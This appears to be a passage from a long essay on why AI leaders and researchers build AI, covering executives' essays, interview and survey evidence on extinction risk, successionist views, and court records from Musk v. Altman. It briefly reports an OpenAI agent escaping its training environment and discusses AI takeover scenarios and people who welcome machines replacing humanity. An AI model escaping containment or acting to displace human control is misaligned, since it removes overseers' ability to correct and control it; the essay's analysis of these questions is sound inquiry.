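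Two writers with opposite expectations about AI thought Sam Altman's essay was trying to persuade its readers. The economics writer James Pethokoukis, who shares Altman's enthusiasm for growth, warned in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* that Altman was "hardly a disinterested observer". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI will go badly by default, complained in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince people everything would be fine.

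Altman's humanitarian and commercial motives are hard to tell apart because both are reasons to build more computing power. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a post from that September, Altman (2025) imagined that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to cure cancer, or to tutor every student on earth. He argued that nobody would want to choose between the two, so OpenAI should build more, eventually adding a gigawatt of infrastructure every week. A few lines later he promised new ideas about financing, given that "increasing compute is the literal key to increasing revenue".

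In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman (2026) admits that some of what OpenAI does looks weird, such as buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. He attributes this to "our fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". Altman is the person best placed to know the reason, but he would also want investors and the public to believe this explanation if the real aim were to outspend Google. Ordinary business strategy can also explain such spending, as it did when Amazon made losses for years while it built warehouses. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that the essay presents two main possibilities, control of superintelligence by a few companies or access for people everywhere, and does not offer a market of many competing providers as an alternative.

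Altman's position changed most in the second half of 2026. In a July interview, which 茄子 (2026) summarised in Chinese in *奥尔特曼最新访谈* ("Altman's latest interview"), he named "AI authoritarianism" as the greatest current risk and argued that trading freedom for safety had always left people worse off in the long run. On 30 November, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender "humanity's control over its own future". In the 2025 essay, Altman had written that "we are about to find out" how far AI might surpass human intelligence.

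Altman and Brockman also give a new reason for limiting how much smarter than people AI can get. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they now think even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Alignment, the first step in 2025, would no longer be enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and the growth of human abilities could include the merge of humans and AI discussed in 2017. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

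After July, one of OpenAI's agents escaped from the closed environment used for training, and in September the company paused work on its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". The Trump administration was also setting up its first system for policing superintelligence developers. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told employees in October about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one scenario, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Altman appeared on the podcast of Andreessen's firm in December, and APPSO, a Chinese technology outlet, noted that a man who had long considered himself an accelerationist was now seriously discussing limits. He may have sincerely wanted them after the agent's escape, or he may have expected regulation anyway and preferred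 rules that also bound his rivals.

### Amodei and the prophets

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has written at greater length than Altman and is more suspicious of this kind of writing. He opens *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by explaining why he had said so little about the benefits of AI. He writes that the technology and many of its benefits seem inevitable and are "fundamentally driven by powerful market forces", whereas people can still change the risks. This gives him a reason to work on safety. It also means that the founder of a company supposedly built on beliefs about humanity's future accepts much of the commercial explanation, at least for why AI is coming.

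Amodei also dislikes AI leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation, and thinks it dangerous to see technological goals "in essentially religious terms". He wants to avoid a "sci-fi" tone too, and gives uploaded minds and space exploration as examples of what puts ordinary readers off, though he doesn't deny that these are possible. He later calls mind uploading almost certainly possible in principle, but leaves it out because it probably lies beyond the five to ten years he is describing. Since he left out space exploration partly because of how readers would react, its absence is weak evidence of what he thinks about it.

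Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel laureates, working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He expects them to defeat most diseases, lift billions of people out of poverty and perhaps strengthen democracy. His hopes for much longer lives and for "biological and cognitive freedom" are somewhat transhumanist, but the values he appeals to are fairness, cooperation and autonomy. Politically, he mainly wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI by securing its supply chain, building quickly and denying adversaries chips, and then to share the benefits with countries that join. Although he sets out to avoid the language of science fiction, he ends with the Culture, the spacefaring civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, as an example of decent values winning.

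The sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), covers the dangers of AI systems that develop goals of their own, terrorists with biological weapons, AI-enabled dictatorship, economic disruption and the indirect effects of very fast change. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the warnings less interesting than the remedies, which include strict export controls on chips and legal limits on surveillance. Amodei also urges leaders of the AI boom to "give away both their wealth and their power", in a passage quoted by the blogger cyanbane in *soup of numbers and operations*.

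UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* describes the second essay as a pivot from the optimism of the first. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, considers it entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before, and the 2024 essay supports this reading, since Amodei wrote there that he would go on talking mostly about risks. He did change his position on speed. In January 2026 he considered stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable, but by the autumn he was publishing essays in favour of pacing it. The January essay is the more cosmic of the two. Its title comes from Carl Sagan's *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence, and Amodei ends by imagining the same test on thousands of worlds.

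### Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Andreessen on abundance

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has described his visions of the future mostly in interviews. He told *Wired* in 2025 that, if all goes well, AGI will cure diseases, find new sources of energy and bring an era of "radical abundance" in which people travel to the stars and "colonize the galaxy", starting around 2030. In the essays discussed here, no other lab leader predicts space colonization so soon. Hassabis is more cautious about policy, calling for an international AGI research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and a body like the nuclear inspectorate to monitor projects elsewhere. Google funds his research from its profits, so he has less need than Altman to excite investors. His interview answers also depend on the questions he was asked, and he might never have raised colonizing the galaxy in an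 essay.

Mark Zuckerberg does not mention humanity's cosmic future in his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wants everyone to have a superintelligent assistant that helps them reach their own goals, be a better friend and become the person they hope to be. He contrasts this with others in the industry who, he says, want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a "dole" of its output. He expects people to use their assistants through devices such as smart glasses, which Meta sells. The letter came out on the day Meta reported its quarterly results, a few weeks after the company had spent over $14 billion on a stake in the data firm Scale AI and begun hiring researchers at very high salaries. A year earlier Zuckerberg had argued that open-source AI was the path forward, but in the letter he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released as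 open source.

Among the leaders, Zuckerberg is the closest to a comparison case. He did not profess to care about the far future of intelligence, and in 2014 he tried to quiet Musk's warnings, yet he also set out to build superintelligence. Evidently, by 2025 a company could join the race without a belief about humanity's cosmic future. His example doesn't show whether such beliefs were needed in 2010, when there was no race to join. Zuckerberg was also following companies whose founders did hold them.

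Andreessen finances AI companies rather than running one, but his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 is the most combative of these texts. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes its vision as a cycle in which intelligence, energy and abundance feed one another, driven by a "techno-capital machine". Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that markets are a form of intelligence. He looks forward to a population of 50 billion on Earth and many more people on other planets. He openly draws on e/acc and lists Beff Jezos first among his patron saints. But while the founders of e/acc profess no loyalty to biology, Andreessen insists that the machine works for human beings and shows no particular interest in successors to humanity.

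In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen asks that nobody slow AI down. He regards deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented as a form of murder. He calls the precautionary principle an enemy and "existential risk" one of the slogans of a long campaign of demoralisation. He and Dario Amodei both expect AI to cure diseases and make the world rich, but they disagree about whether anything could go badly enough wrong to justify waiting.

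### Scoring the texts

Anyone who quotes essays this way can choose passages that suit their argument. Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to reduce this risk in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* by scoring a fixed set of texts. He defines the "techno-supremacy doctrine" as excessive trust in technology to solve complex social problems. People who hold it see such problems as technical, look for a single fix, assume that a technical fix is better than any other kind, and have an almost religious confidence in what technology will do.

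He started with 19 people: the chief executives and technology chiefs of the chipmaker Nvidia and the five leading suppliers of generative AI models, the managing partners of large venture capital firms that had backed OpenAI or Anthropic, and Zuckerberg and Musk. He found 32 blog posts, op-eds and book chapters by them that were at least 750 words long and had been published since 2017. He then ranked the writers by how much they had written and on how many different dates, and chose two texts by each of the top seven. The final 14 were by Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman (by then at Microsoft) and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

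Pérez-Urbina labelled these texts sentence by sentence. Twelve codes mark expressions of the doctrine, such as "utopian future" or "progress driver" (the idea that technology is the main or inevitable engine of progress), and matching codes mark sentences that contradict them. Ten more record how the author responds to worries about AI, from acknowledging a risk to dismissing it. He counted each code per thousand words, gave the more central codes a weight of two and the rest a weight of one, and added them up into a "pro" score and an "anti" score. Two measures follow:

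adherence = pro − anti

balance = min(pro, anti) / (pro + anti)

Adherence is positive when a text leans towards the doctrine. Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one.

In the paper's worked example, a text of 2,000 words has six "progress driver" sentences, with a weight of two, and four that put efficiency first, with a weight of one. At three and two sentences per thousand words, they contribute 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. Responses that reinforce the doctrine when addressing worries add 2, for a pro score of 10. If contradictions of the doctrine score 1 and critical responses 4, the anti score is 5. Adherence is then 10 − 5 = 5 and balance is 5/15, or about 0.33, so the text favours the doctrine but includes some opposing material.

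The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the 14 texts varied very widely. Andreessen's two texts and Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (2024) were extreme and one-sided in its favour. At the other end were the remarks Amodei prepared for a 2023 summit about Anthropic's safety policy. Ten texts combined a utopian future with technology as the driver of progress. In 13, the author acknowledged risks, then managed, justified or resolved them in a way that favoured technology. Andreessen acknowledged none in his manifesto. Pérez-Urbina puts *Machines of Loving Grace* and an article by Suleyman in a milder category, "benign techno-optimism", because they temper high hopes with political and social remedies.

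Pérez-Urbina also finds a shift after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Pichai went from slightly critical in 2020, when he was calling for regulation, to strongly favourable in 2025, and Khosla moved the same way between 2017 and 2024. Five of the seven authors had a higher adherence score in their later text. Pérez-Urbina attributes the change to technical breakthroughs, a surge of investment in AI, rivalry with China and a reaction against the safety talk of early 2023.

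The evidence for this shift is weaker than it looks. Only Pichai and Khosla have texts in the sample from both before and after ChatGPT's launch. Altman's score rose between an op-ed in July 2024 and a blog post that September, but Pérez-Urbina cautions that a different audience or occasion could explain such a difference. He also reports that four of the five texts that marginalise concerns the most date from the later period. But so do ten of all 14 texts, and five texts drawn at random would include at least four later ones more than half the time. Pérez-Urbina's explanations for the shift are mostly commercial and political, so if the shift is real, it weakens the case for treating these essays as evidence of what their writers believe.

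The scores also depend on one person's judgement, since Pérez-Urbina devised the codes, chose the weights and applied them himself. Some of his choices are debatable. A researcher gains as many points towards the doctrine for proposing a technical safeguard against a danger as for dismissing the danger. Musk and Hassabis, who talk about space more than most, are left out because neither had published an eligible text.

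Above all, the scale measures faith in technology, not belief in a cosmic value ideology. A person who expected AI to cure cancer and cared nothing for other galaxies could score very high. If Bostrom wrote an essay asking for a treaty to protect 10³⁸ future lives, he might well score as a critic of the doctrine.

### Inevitability and hype

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare visions of the future more directly, through one text from each of three camps. The texts are Andreessen's manifesto, *The Problem* by Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR. They examine what future each camp hopes for, who wins and loses, what part science plays and how much people can still change. MIRI wants humanity to survive and asks for an international halt or strict control, with an "off switch". Andreessen wants expansion and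 calls for freedom from regulation. DAIR wants technology that serves marginalised communities and defends the right to refuse harmful systems altogether.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps present the course of AI as predetermined, and that this narrows the choices governments consider. That fits Andreessen better than the others. People who ask for an off switch think somebody could use it, and DAIR says it treats AI as something people can reshape or reject. The paper also examines only one manifesto per camp, and none comes from a company that builds leading models. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows how much the policy each camp favors depends on the outcome it fears.

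In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves is more interested in what such visions accomplish. He uses "deep hype" to mean overpromising sustained over many years, in which stories about a technology that doesn't exist yet make it look both desirable and urgent. Ordinary product hype collapses when customers try the product, but a promise about the eventual future of civilisation has no date by which it must come true, so it can keep attracting money and political support despite repeated disappointments. Like the commercial explanation, this one applies equally whether or not a company's leaders believe what they say.

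### What leaders ask for and what they stand to gain

The requests in these essays mostly serve the interests of the people making them. Altman asks for more computing power and wide access to AI, and OpenAI sells access to AI. Amodei's export controls would hold back Chinese competitors, Zuckerberg's assistants would run on Meta's devices, and lighter regulation would help the companies Andreessen has invested in. The beliefs may still be sincere, since people who think cheap AI will save the world are likely to found a company that sells it. But people writing their own essays rarely choose to discuss cases where their interests and convictions conflict, so the essays show which beliefs they profess but not whether those beliefs motivated them.

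A few public statements do seem to go against the author's interest. Altman called for regulation in 2015, though he did not yet have an AI company. Amodei has appealed to the winners of the AI boom to give up wealth and power, and OpenAI has said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Publishing these statements required little sacrifice. Any larger sacrifice would come later, if the company had to give up a model, a market or a vote, and the evidence would be in its accounts and contracts.

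A person can publicly call for something that appears to go against their own interests while doing the opposite. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Pérez-Urbina notes that 18 of the 19 executives and investors he examines did not sign. The exception was Musk, who had incorporated xAI earlier that month.

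## Interviews and surveys of people who build AI

Chief executives' essays are poor evidence of what their employees think. Jasmine Sun, a journalist in San Francisco, held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Some of the researchers were her friends, and others were acquaintances or strangers. She described what she had heard in a June 2026 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism.

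### Why researchers build it

Sun asked the researchers what advice they would give an ordinary American 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them told her they had no idea. Their politics and their hopes for AI varied, but the vast majority of people she knows in the industry expect it to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. She also found that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everybody was "not an uncommon belief" among lab researchers. Sun says she probably wouldn't build something she thought that dangerous, so she asked them why they did.

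The most common reason for working on AI was hope. If AI goes well, these researchers expect it to cure every disease, perhaps make people immortal, and produce goods so cheaply that nobody needs to work. Many also believed that AI development was inevitable. A frightened employee of Anthropic can reason that its competitors would carry on if it stopped, and that a worried person does more good inside a lab than outside it. Some wanted shares in an AI company before their own labour lost its value.

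The hope of immortality is transhumanist, but people can want a cure for cancer without any ideology, and none of these reasons depends on what happens in other galaxies. The desire for shares is harder to classify because it seems to support the commercial explanation, but these researchers want equity partly because they believe AGI will make wages worthless. Without that belief, the salaries would still attract them, though perhaps fewer would feel they had to join now.

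Sun doesn't say how many interviews she did, and nobody else can check them. Anonymous employees can admit things that might get them fired, but a researcher talking to a journalist who may also be a friend still wants to look decent. "I can make it safer" is a more flattering reason than "I want the money", so if the answers are biased, they probably understate how much money matters.

Some lab researchers have spoken under their own names. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by 2030 and that "this is not a marketing stunt". He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, they voice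 more alarm in private than in public, the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were marketing. According to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, a colleague who still works at Anthropic agreed with Coxon. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that figure "ridiculously high".

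Coxon gave up a job to say this, so he is probably sincere, but his account of his colleagues is still hearsay. It was also easier for others to join in because Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said only days earlier that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). A researcher who put the risk at one in a thousand had no particular reason to post that week.

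Outsiders have disputed the forecast more than the sincerity of those making it. The security experts Hall consulted thought the incidents recorded so far called for tighter oversight rather than panic. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman is less charitable in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), where he suggests that people in AI treat superintelligence both as a Holy Grail and as "a cool doomsday scenario to scare all of us with". Even if some of them enjoy the drama, that would not explain why they would be more frightened in private.

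### People who would hand over control

Sun also met people who were indifferent to whether humans stay in charge, or preferred that they not. She calls their views "successionist-lite". One man at a conference workshop told her that everyone else there was worried about what would happen to humans after AGI, but that he worried humans, whom he called "the monkeys", would still be "running the show". Another man, whom she describes as very influential, told her he was much more interested in what AIs would be doing with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year.

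Sun does not think this view is common in the labs. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, asked whether such people were merely posturing. Sun conceded that there is a good deal of hyperbole, but she takes edgy jokes seriously because people use them to express things they feel they can't say outright. That is reasonable for a reporter, but the jokes are poor evidence of how many people hold the view, because a convinced successionist and someone who enjoys shocking journalists could make the same remark.

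An October 2025 essay in the Wall Street Journal, excerpted at length in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, named the group the "cheerful apocalyptics". The essayist asked Richard Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", and that if people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their extinction would be OK. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft but was not speaking for it, recalled AI researchers saying that having children makes people too committed to the human species. He said such talk was common at their dinners and parties. He thought there were few real believers, but that "they happen to be positioned in stations of great influence".

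Sun and Lanier agree that successionists are few and well placed. Two accounts are better evidence than one, but they move in overlapping circles and neither names anyone, so they could be describing the same half-dozen people. Their claim about influence matters much more than their claim about numbers, and it is harder to check without names. The people the Journal's essayist does name include Larry Page, who controlled the company that bought DeepMind, and Sutton, a university professor who once helped to lead a DeepMind office in Canada but does not run a leading lab.

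Daniel Faggella organises the most visible gatherings for people interested in these ideas. One was the "Worthy Successor" symposium, which Sigal Samuel reported on for Vox in May 2026. Brad Carson's objection there shows that not every attendee agreed with the ideas. Faggella has said more about the guests at an event on the "posthuman transition", which he held in a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Tangermann reports in *Perchance to Dream* that Faggella boasted of hosting philosophers and "AI founders from $100 million to $5 billion valuations".

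Investors value OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at many times $5 billion, so the founders Faggella described came from smaller companies. Employees of the leading labs could still have attended, including someone with a say in what a lab trains or releases. But Faggella complained that people in the big labs know AGI is likely to end humanity and don't talk about it. Hosts usually exaggerate the importance of their guests, and even his account doesn't place the head of a leading lab at the party.

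### What surveys measure

Interviews can show that some people in the labs hold a belief, but estimating how common it is requires a survey with a known sample. Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the largest such survey in 2023. They received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those they invited. They asked how likely AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

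Other respondents received different wordings. When Grace and colleagues limited the question to the next hundred years, the mean was 14.4 per cent, a figure that also appears in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). When they specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause of the catastrophe, the median rose to 10 per cent. Taken literally, this makes no sense, because a catastrophe from one particular cause cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. The respondents probably had no settled number in mind, and a more vivid description led them to a higher one.

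Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of researchers who responded saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). That agrees with what Sun heard. But many people didn't respond, so the true share could be quite different. If worried researchers were twice as likely as their colleagues to answer, the lower figure of about 38 per cent would correspond to only 23 per cent of everyone Grace and colleagues invited. If researchers who found the subject silly were more likely to answer, the true share would be higher than the survey found.

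Self-selection can have large effects. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk, the organisers asked their audience an adapted version of the same question, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to come, though the organisers had also changed the wording and the answer format, and AI had advanced for two more years. People at a symposium on successors to humanity are probably at least as unusual.

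The 2023 survey also drew its respondents from the whole field rather than from lab staff specifically, so a respondent might publish on medical imaging at a university and never have met anyone from OpenAI. A few hundred senior people at the labs could hold very different views without visibly changing the average.

Surveys about extinction cannot measure cosmic value ideologies. Someone can be terrified of extinction because of their children, without thinking about 10³⁸ future minds. People can also expect AI to replace humanity without wanting it to. Coxon thinks AI may well kill everyone and is appalled. A successionist might give the same probability and be pleased, or might give a very low one because they don't consider a deliberate handover to worthy machines "disempowerment".

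Severin Field came closer to asking people what they want in a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). One question was "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" Respondents could choose never, "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", or as fast as possible. The answers separate accelerationists from everyone else but do not show motives. Someone who chooses "as fast as possible" may want a cure for a sick parent, a return on shares or a galaxy full of machines. Someone who follows Bostrom's 2003 argument would probably choose "eventually, but not soon", and so might a careful successionist.

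Field also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety ideas were the least worried about catastrophe. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worried, or because worried people are more likely to seek them out. Longer conversations, such as the structured interviews Vael Gates has held with around 100 AI experts about their views on risk, could help distinguish between these explanations. Asking the same people about their views before and after they first read the arguments would help more.

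*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that accelerationism dominates the field. It is consistent with the determinism Sun describes, since a researcher can want everybody to slow down but keep working because they believe one resignation will change nothing. Nor does it rule out successionists among the respondents, since one as wary of a race as Faggella could sincerely have voted with the majority.

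A survey that tried to measure the belief directly would need at least two questions. The first would be how likely AI is to take over the major decisions in society. The second would be whether people should keep the final say even if the AIs were conscious and would govern well. These questions would still miss people who hope to become posthuman themselves. Torres divides them into those who hold the "coexistence view", that ordinary humans will live on alongside posthumans, and those who hold the "replacement view". A third question would need to be what should happen to people who decline to be upgraded.

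### Status and scarce researchers

Even if successionists and accelerationists are as rare in the labs as Sun thinks, they could influence the labs by changing what other people find respectable. Sun argues that very few people can build frontier AI. Labs have offered some of them $100 million packages, and where they choose to work matters a great deal. In the start-up and venture capital world, "doomer" has become an insult for anyone who wants to slow down. Young engineers there can win more admiration by joining a company like Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's Mechanize, which advertises that it will automate all labour. Sun believes that this steers impressionable people, who need not hold any view about the cosmos, away from safety work and towards capabilities research, which makes models more powerful.

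Sun says, however, that the insult has less force at the labs, where many people are "doomers" themselves, and that technical safety research has prestige because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have taken up the cause. Unaligned models are also hard to sell, so the companies have a commercial reason to employ people who align them. If status has the effect she describes, it is probably among students who have not yet chosen a field, or in jobs outside the labs. She worries more about independent policy researchers and journalists, who earn less and whose peers mock them for believing in existential risk.

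She also describes people joining labs more out of fear than for status. In private conversations, young workers told her they had chosen AI labs over other jobs because they feared ending up in a "permanent underclass" once AI does most of the work. A friend of hers at Berkeley said that about half of her doctoral cohort had decided to finish early and join labs. The phrase "permanent underclass" is partly a joke, as both Sun and Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, acknowledge. A secondhand account of one cohort is also weak evidence, and very high salaries alone would have drawn students away, whatever they believed about the future.

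Sun's hypothesis about status concerns what researchers want to do, so the best evidence would be applications per post and the choices of people who held offers for both safety and capabilities work at similar pay. Staff counts would not settle the question. If a lab grew in a year from 100 capabilities researchers and 20 safety researchers to 300 and 30, the safety share would fall from one in six to one in eleven, but perhaps only because the lab created few safety posts and turned hundreds of applicants away. Labs have records of applications and offers. An outside researcher could get some of the same information by asking doctoral students each year which offers they had, which they accepted and what their friends thought of the alternatives, before they had time to revise their accounts in hindsight.

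Coxon's resignation offers a natural test of whether status influences what researchers work on, because it made worry about AI far more respectable within a few days while salaries stayed roughly the same. If status does have this influence, applications for safety work should have risen that autumn compared with applications for capabilities work. They might also have risen because Coxon persuaded people that the danger was real. But he didn't need to persuade researchers who were already convinced before September, so if they also began to move into safety, the likelier reason is that it had stopped being embarrassing.

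## Court records on why OpenAI was founded

Elon Musk sued Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, alleging that they had taken his donations to a charity and turned the charity into a business that made them rich. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and the founders testified under oath. The dispute also made public their emails, text messages and private notes from 2015 onwards. These are probably the best evidence of why anyone founded a leading AI company, because a lawsuit can force people to hand over what they wrote at the time, including things they might leave out when explaining their motives to a journalist.

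### Musk's quarrel with Page

Musk, the first witness, told the jury that OpenAI exists because of a remark Larry Page made to him in 2015. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk described a meeting at which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. Musk said he thought Page was not taking the risks seriously, and that Page then called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

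If the story is true, OpenAI grew out of a disagreement between a successionist and a man who did not want humanity to be replaced. Its founding would then be an unusually clear case of beliefs about the far future leading someone to start a company.

Musk had told this story before he sued OpenAI. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* summarises the version in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of him. In it, Musk argues that AI might replace humans entirely unless people build in safeguards, and Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence. Musk replies that human consciousness is a precious flicker of light in the universe that nobody should snuff out. By the time the biography appeared, however, Musk had founded xAI to compete with OpenAI.

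In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark recalled Page praising digital life. According to the Wall Street Journal essay excerpted on Slashdot, Page added that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds and that people should let the best minds win. Tegmark wrote seven years before the lawsuit and was not a party to it, so he is a better witness than Musk to what Page believed. But Tegmark worries about AI, and Musk had donated to his institute. His recollection is also not evidence that the conversation made Musk do anything.

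Accounts differ on when the quarrel took place. Isaacson puts it at Musk's birthday party in 2013. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, following the New York Times, puts it at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in 2015. The Journal's essayist dates Page's speech to 2017, when OpenAI was more than a year old, probably by confusing the date of the conversation with that of the book.

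The date matters because Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk by email on 25 May 2015, and Musk agreed to a detailed outline on 24 June, four days before he turned 44. If Page first called him a speciesist at that birthday party, Musk had already agreed to the plan. If it was in 2013, the remark could have been troubling him for two years. The two men may also have had the same argument several times, in which case Musk could be right about its effect even if he has the year wrong. According to Fortune (2023), the friendship collapsed when Musk hired Ilya Sutskever away from Google for OpenAI, which would mean that founding OpenAI ended the friendship.

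Page does not appear to have given his side in public. The closest he came was a 2014 interview with Charlie Rose, which Fortune also quotes, in which he said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity and called Musk's plan to go to Mars "to back up humanity" a worthy goal. Someone indifferent to human survival would be unlikely to praise that goal, though Page could have valued humans and also thought it wrong to hold back whatever came after them. The case for calling him a successionist still depends on the recollections of people who disagreed with him.

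### The emails of 2015 and 2016

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces Altman's first email to Musk, in which Altman concluded that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. He therefore thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the researchers earned what people make at a successful start-up. The email does not mention digital life. A month later he added that safety should be a "first-class requirement" and that five people, including Musk, Bill Gates and himself, should govern the project.

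This argument for joining a race requires the belief that AGI is coming regardless and that it matters a great deal who builds it. It doesn't require any belief about humanity's future in space or the value of future minds. Altman was also pitching to Musk, a rich man whose fears he knew. The best evidence of his sincerity is that he had published similar fears on his blog that February. He had also called publicly for regulation that year, yet in June he advised Musk that an open letter on the subject should wait until the laboratory was under way. He expected more people to support it by then. His advice is also consistent with not wanting new rules to get in his way.

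The founders discussed the practical uses of a mission frankly. In November, Brockman told Musk he wanted to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", and added that this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk replied that they should announce $1 billion in funding rather than $100 million, so as not to sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever others did not provide. In December, while editing the launch announcement, he reminded Altman that the whole point of it was to attract talented people.

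One private remark about openness conflicts with what the founders were saying in public. In January 2016 an acquaintance warned Musk that giving away AI research might make the world more dangerous. Sutskever answered, in an email to the other founders, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". Ten years later Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that one of OpenAI's betrayals was abandoning open source, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026).

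A mission helps with recruitment only if some recruits care about it, and several people gave up a good deal of money to join OpenAI. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his whole team large counteroffers, and OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000. Even then, the founding researchers earned $275,000 a year, plus some stock in Y Combinator's start-ups, while one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Their willingness to accept less money is better evidence of conviction than anything the founders wrote about themselves, although researchers may also accept lower pay to work with brilliant colleagues or to publish freely.

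Musk's fear of Google also seems to have been real. In February 2016 Brockman asked him how much to pay new staff, and Musk told him to spend whatever it took. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if it won, its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be very bad news. He was writing to a colleague who already agreed with him, so he had no need to perform. But the fear he expressed there was that one company would rule the world, whereas the fear he described in his testimony was that machines would replace humanity with Page's blessing. Neither he nor Altman mentions the quarrel with Page in the published emails from 2015.

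### The 2017 dispute over control

By the summer of 2017 the founders had realised how much computing power they would need. Sutskever told Musk in July that OpenAI should go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and increase its hardware spending exponentially each year. He thought somebody could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, a hopeful estimate but still far more than donors were likely to give. The next day Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Musk had already suggested setting up an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit in November 2015, before OpenAI launched.

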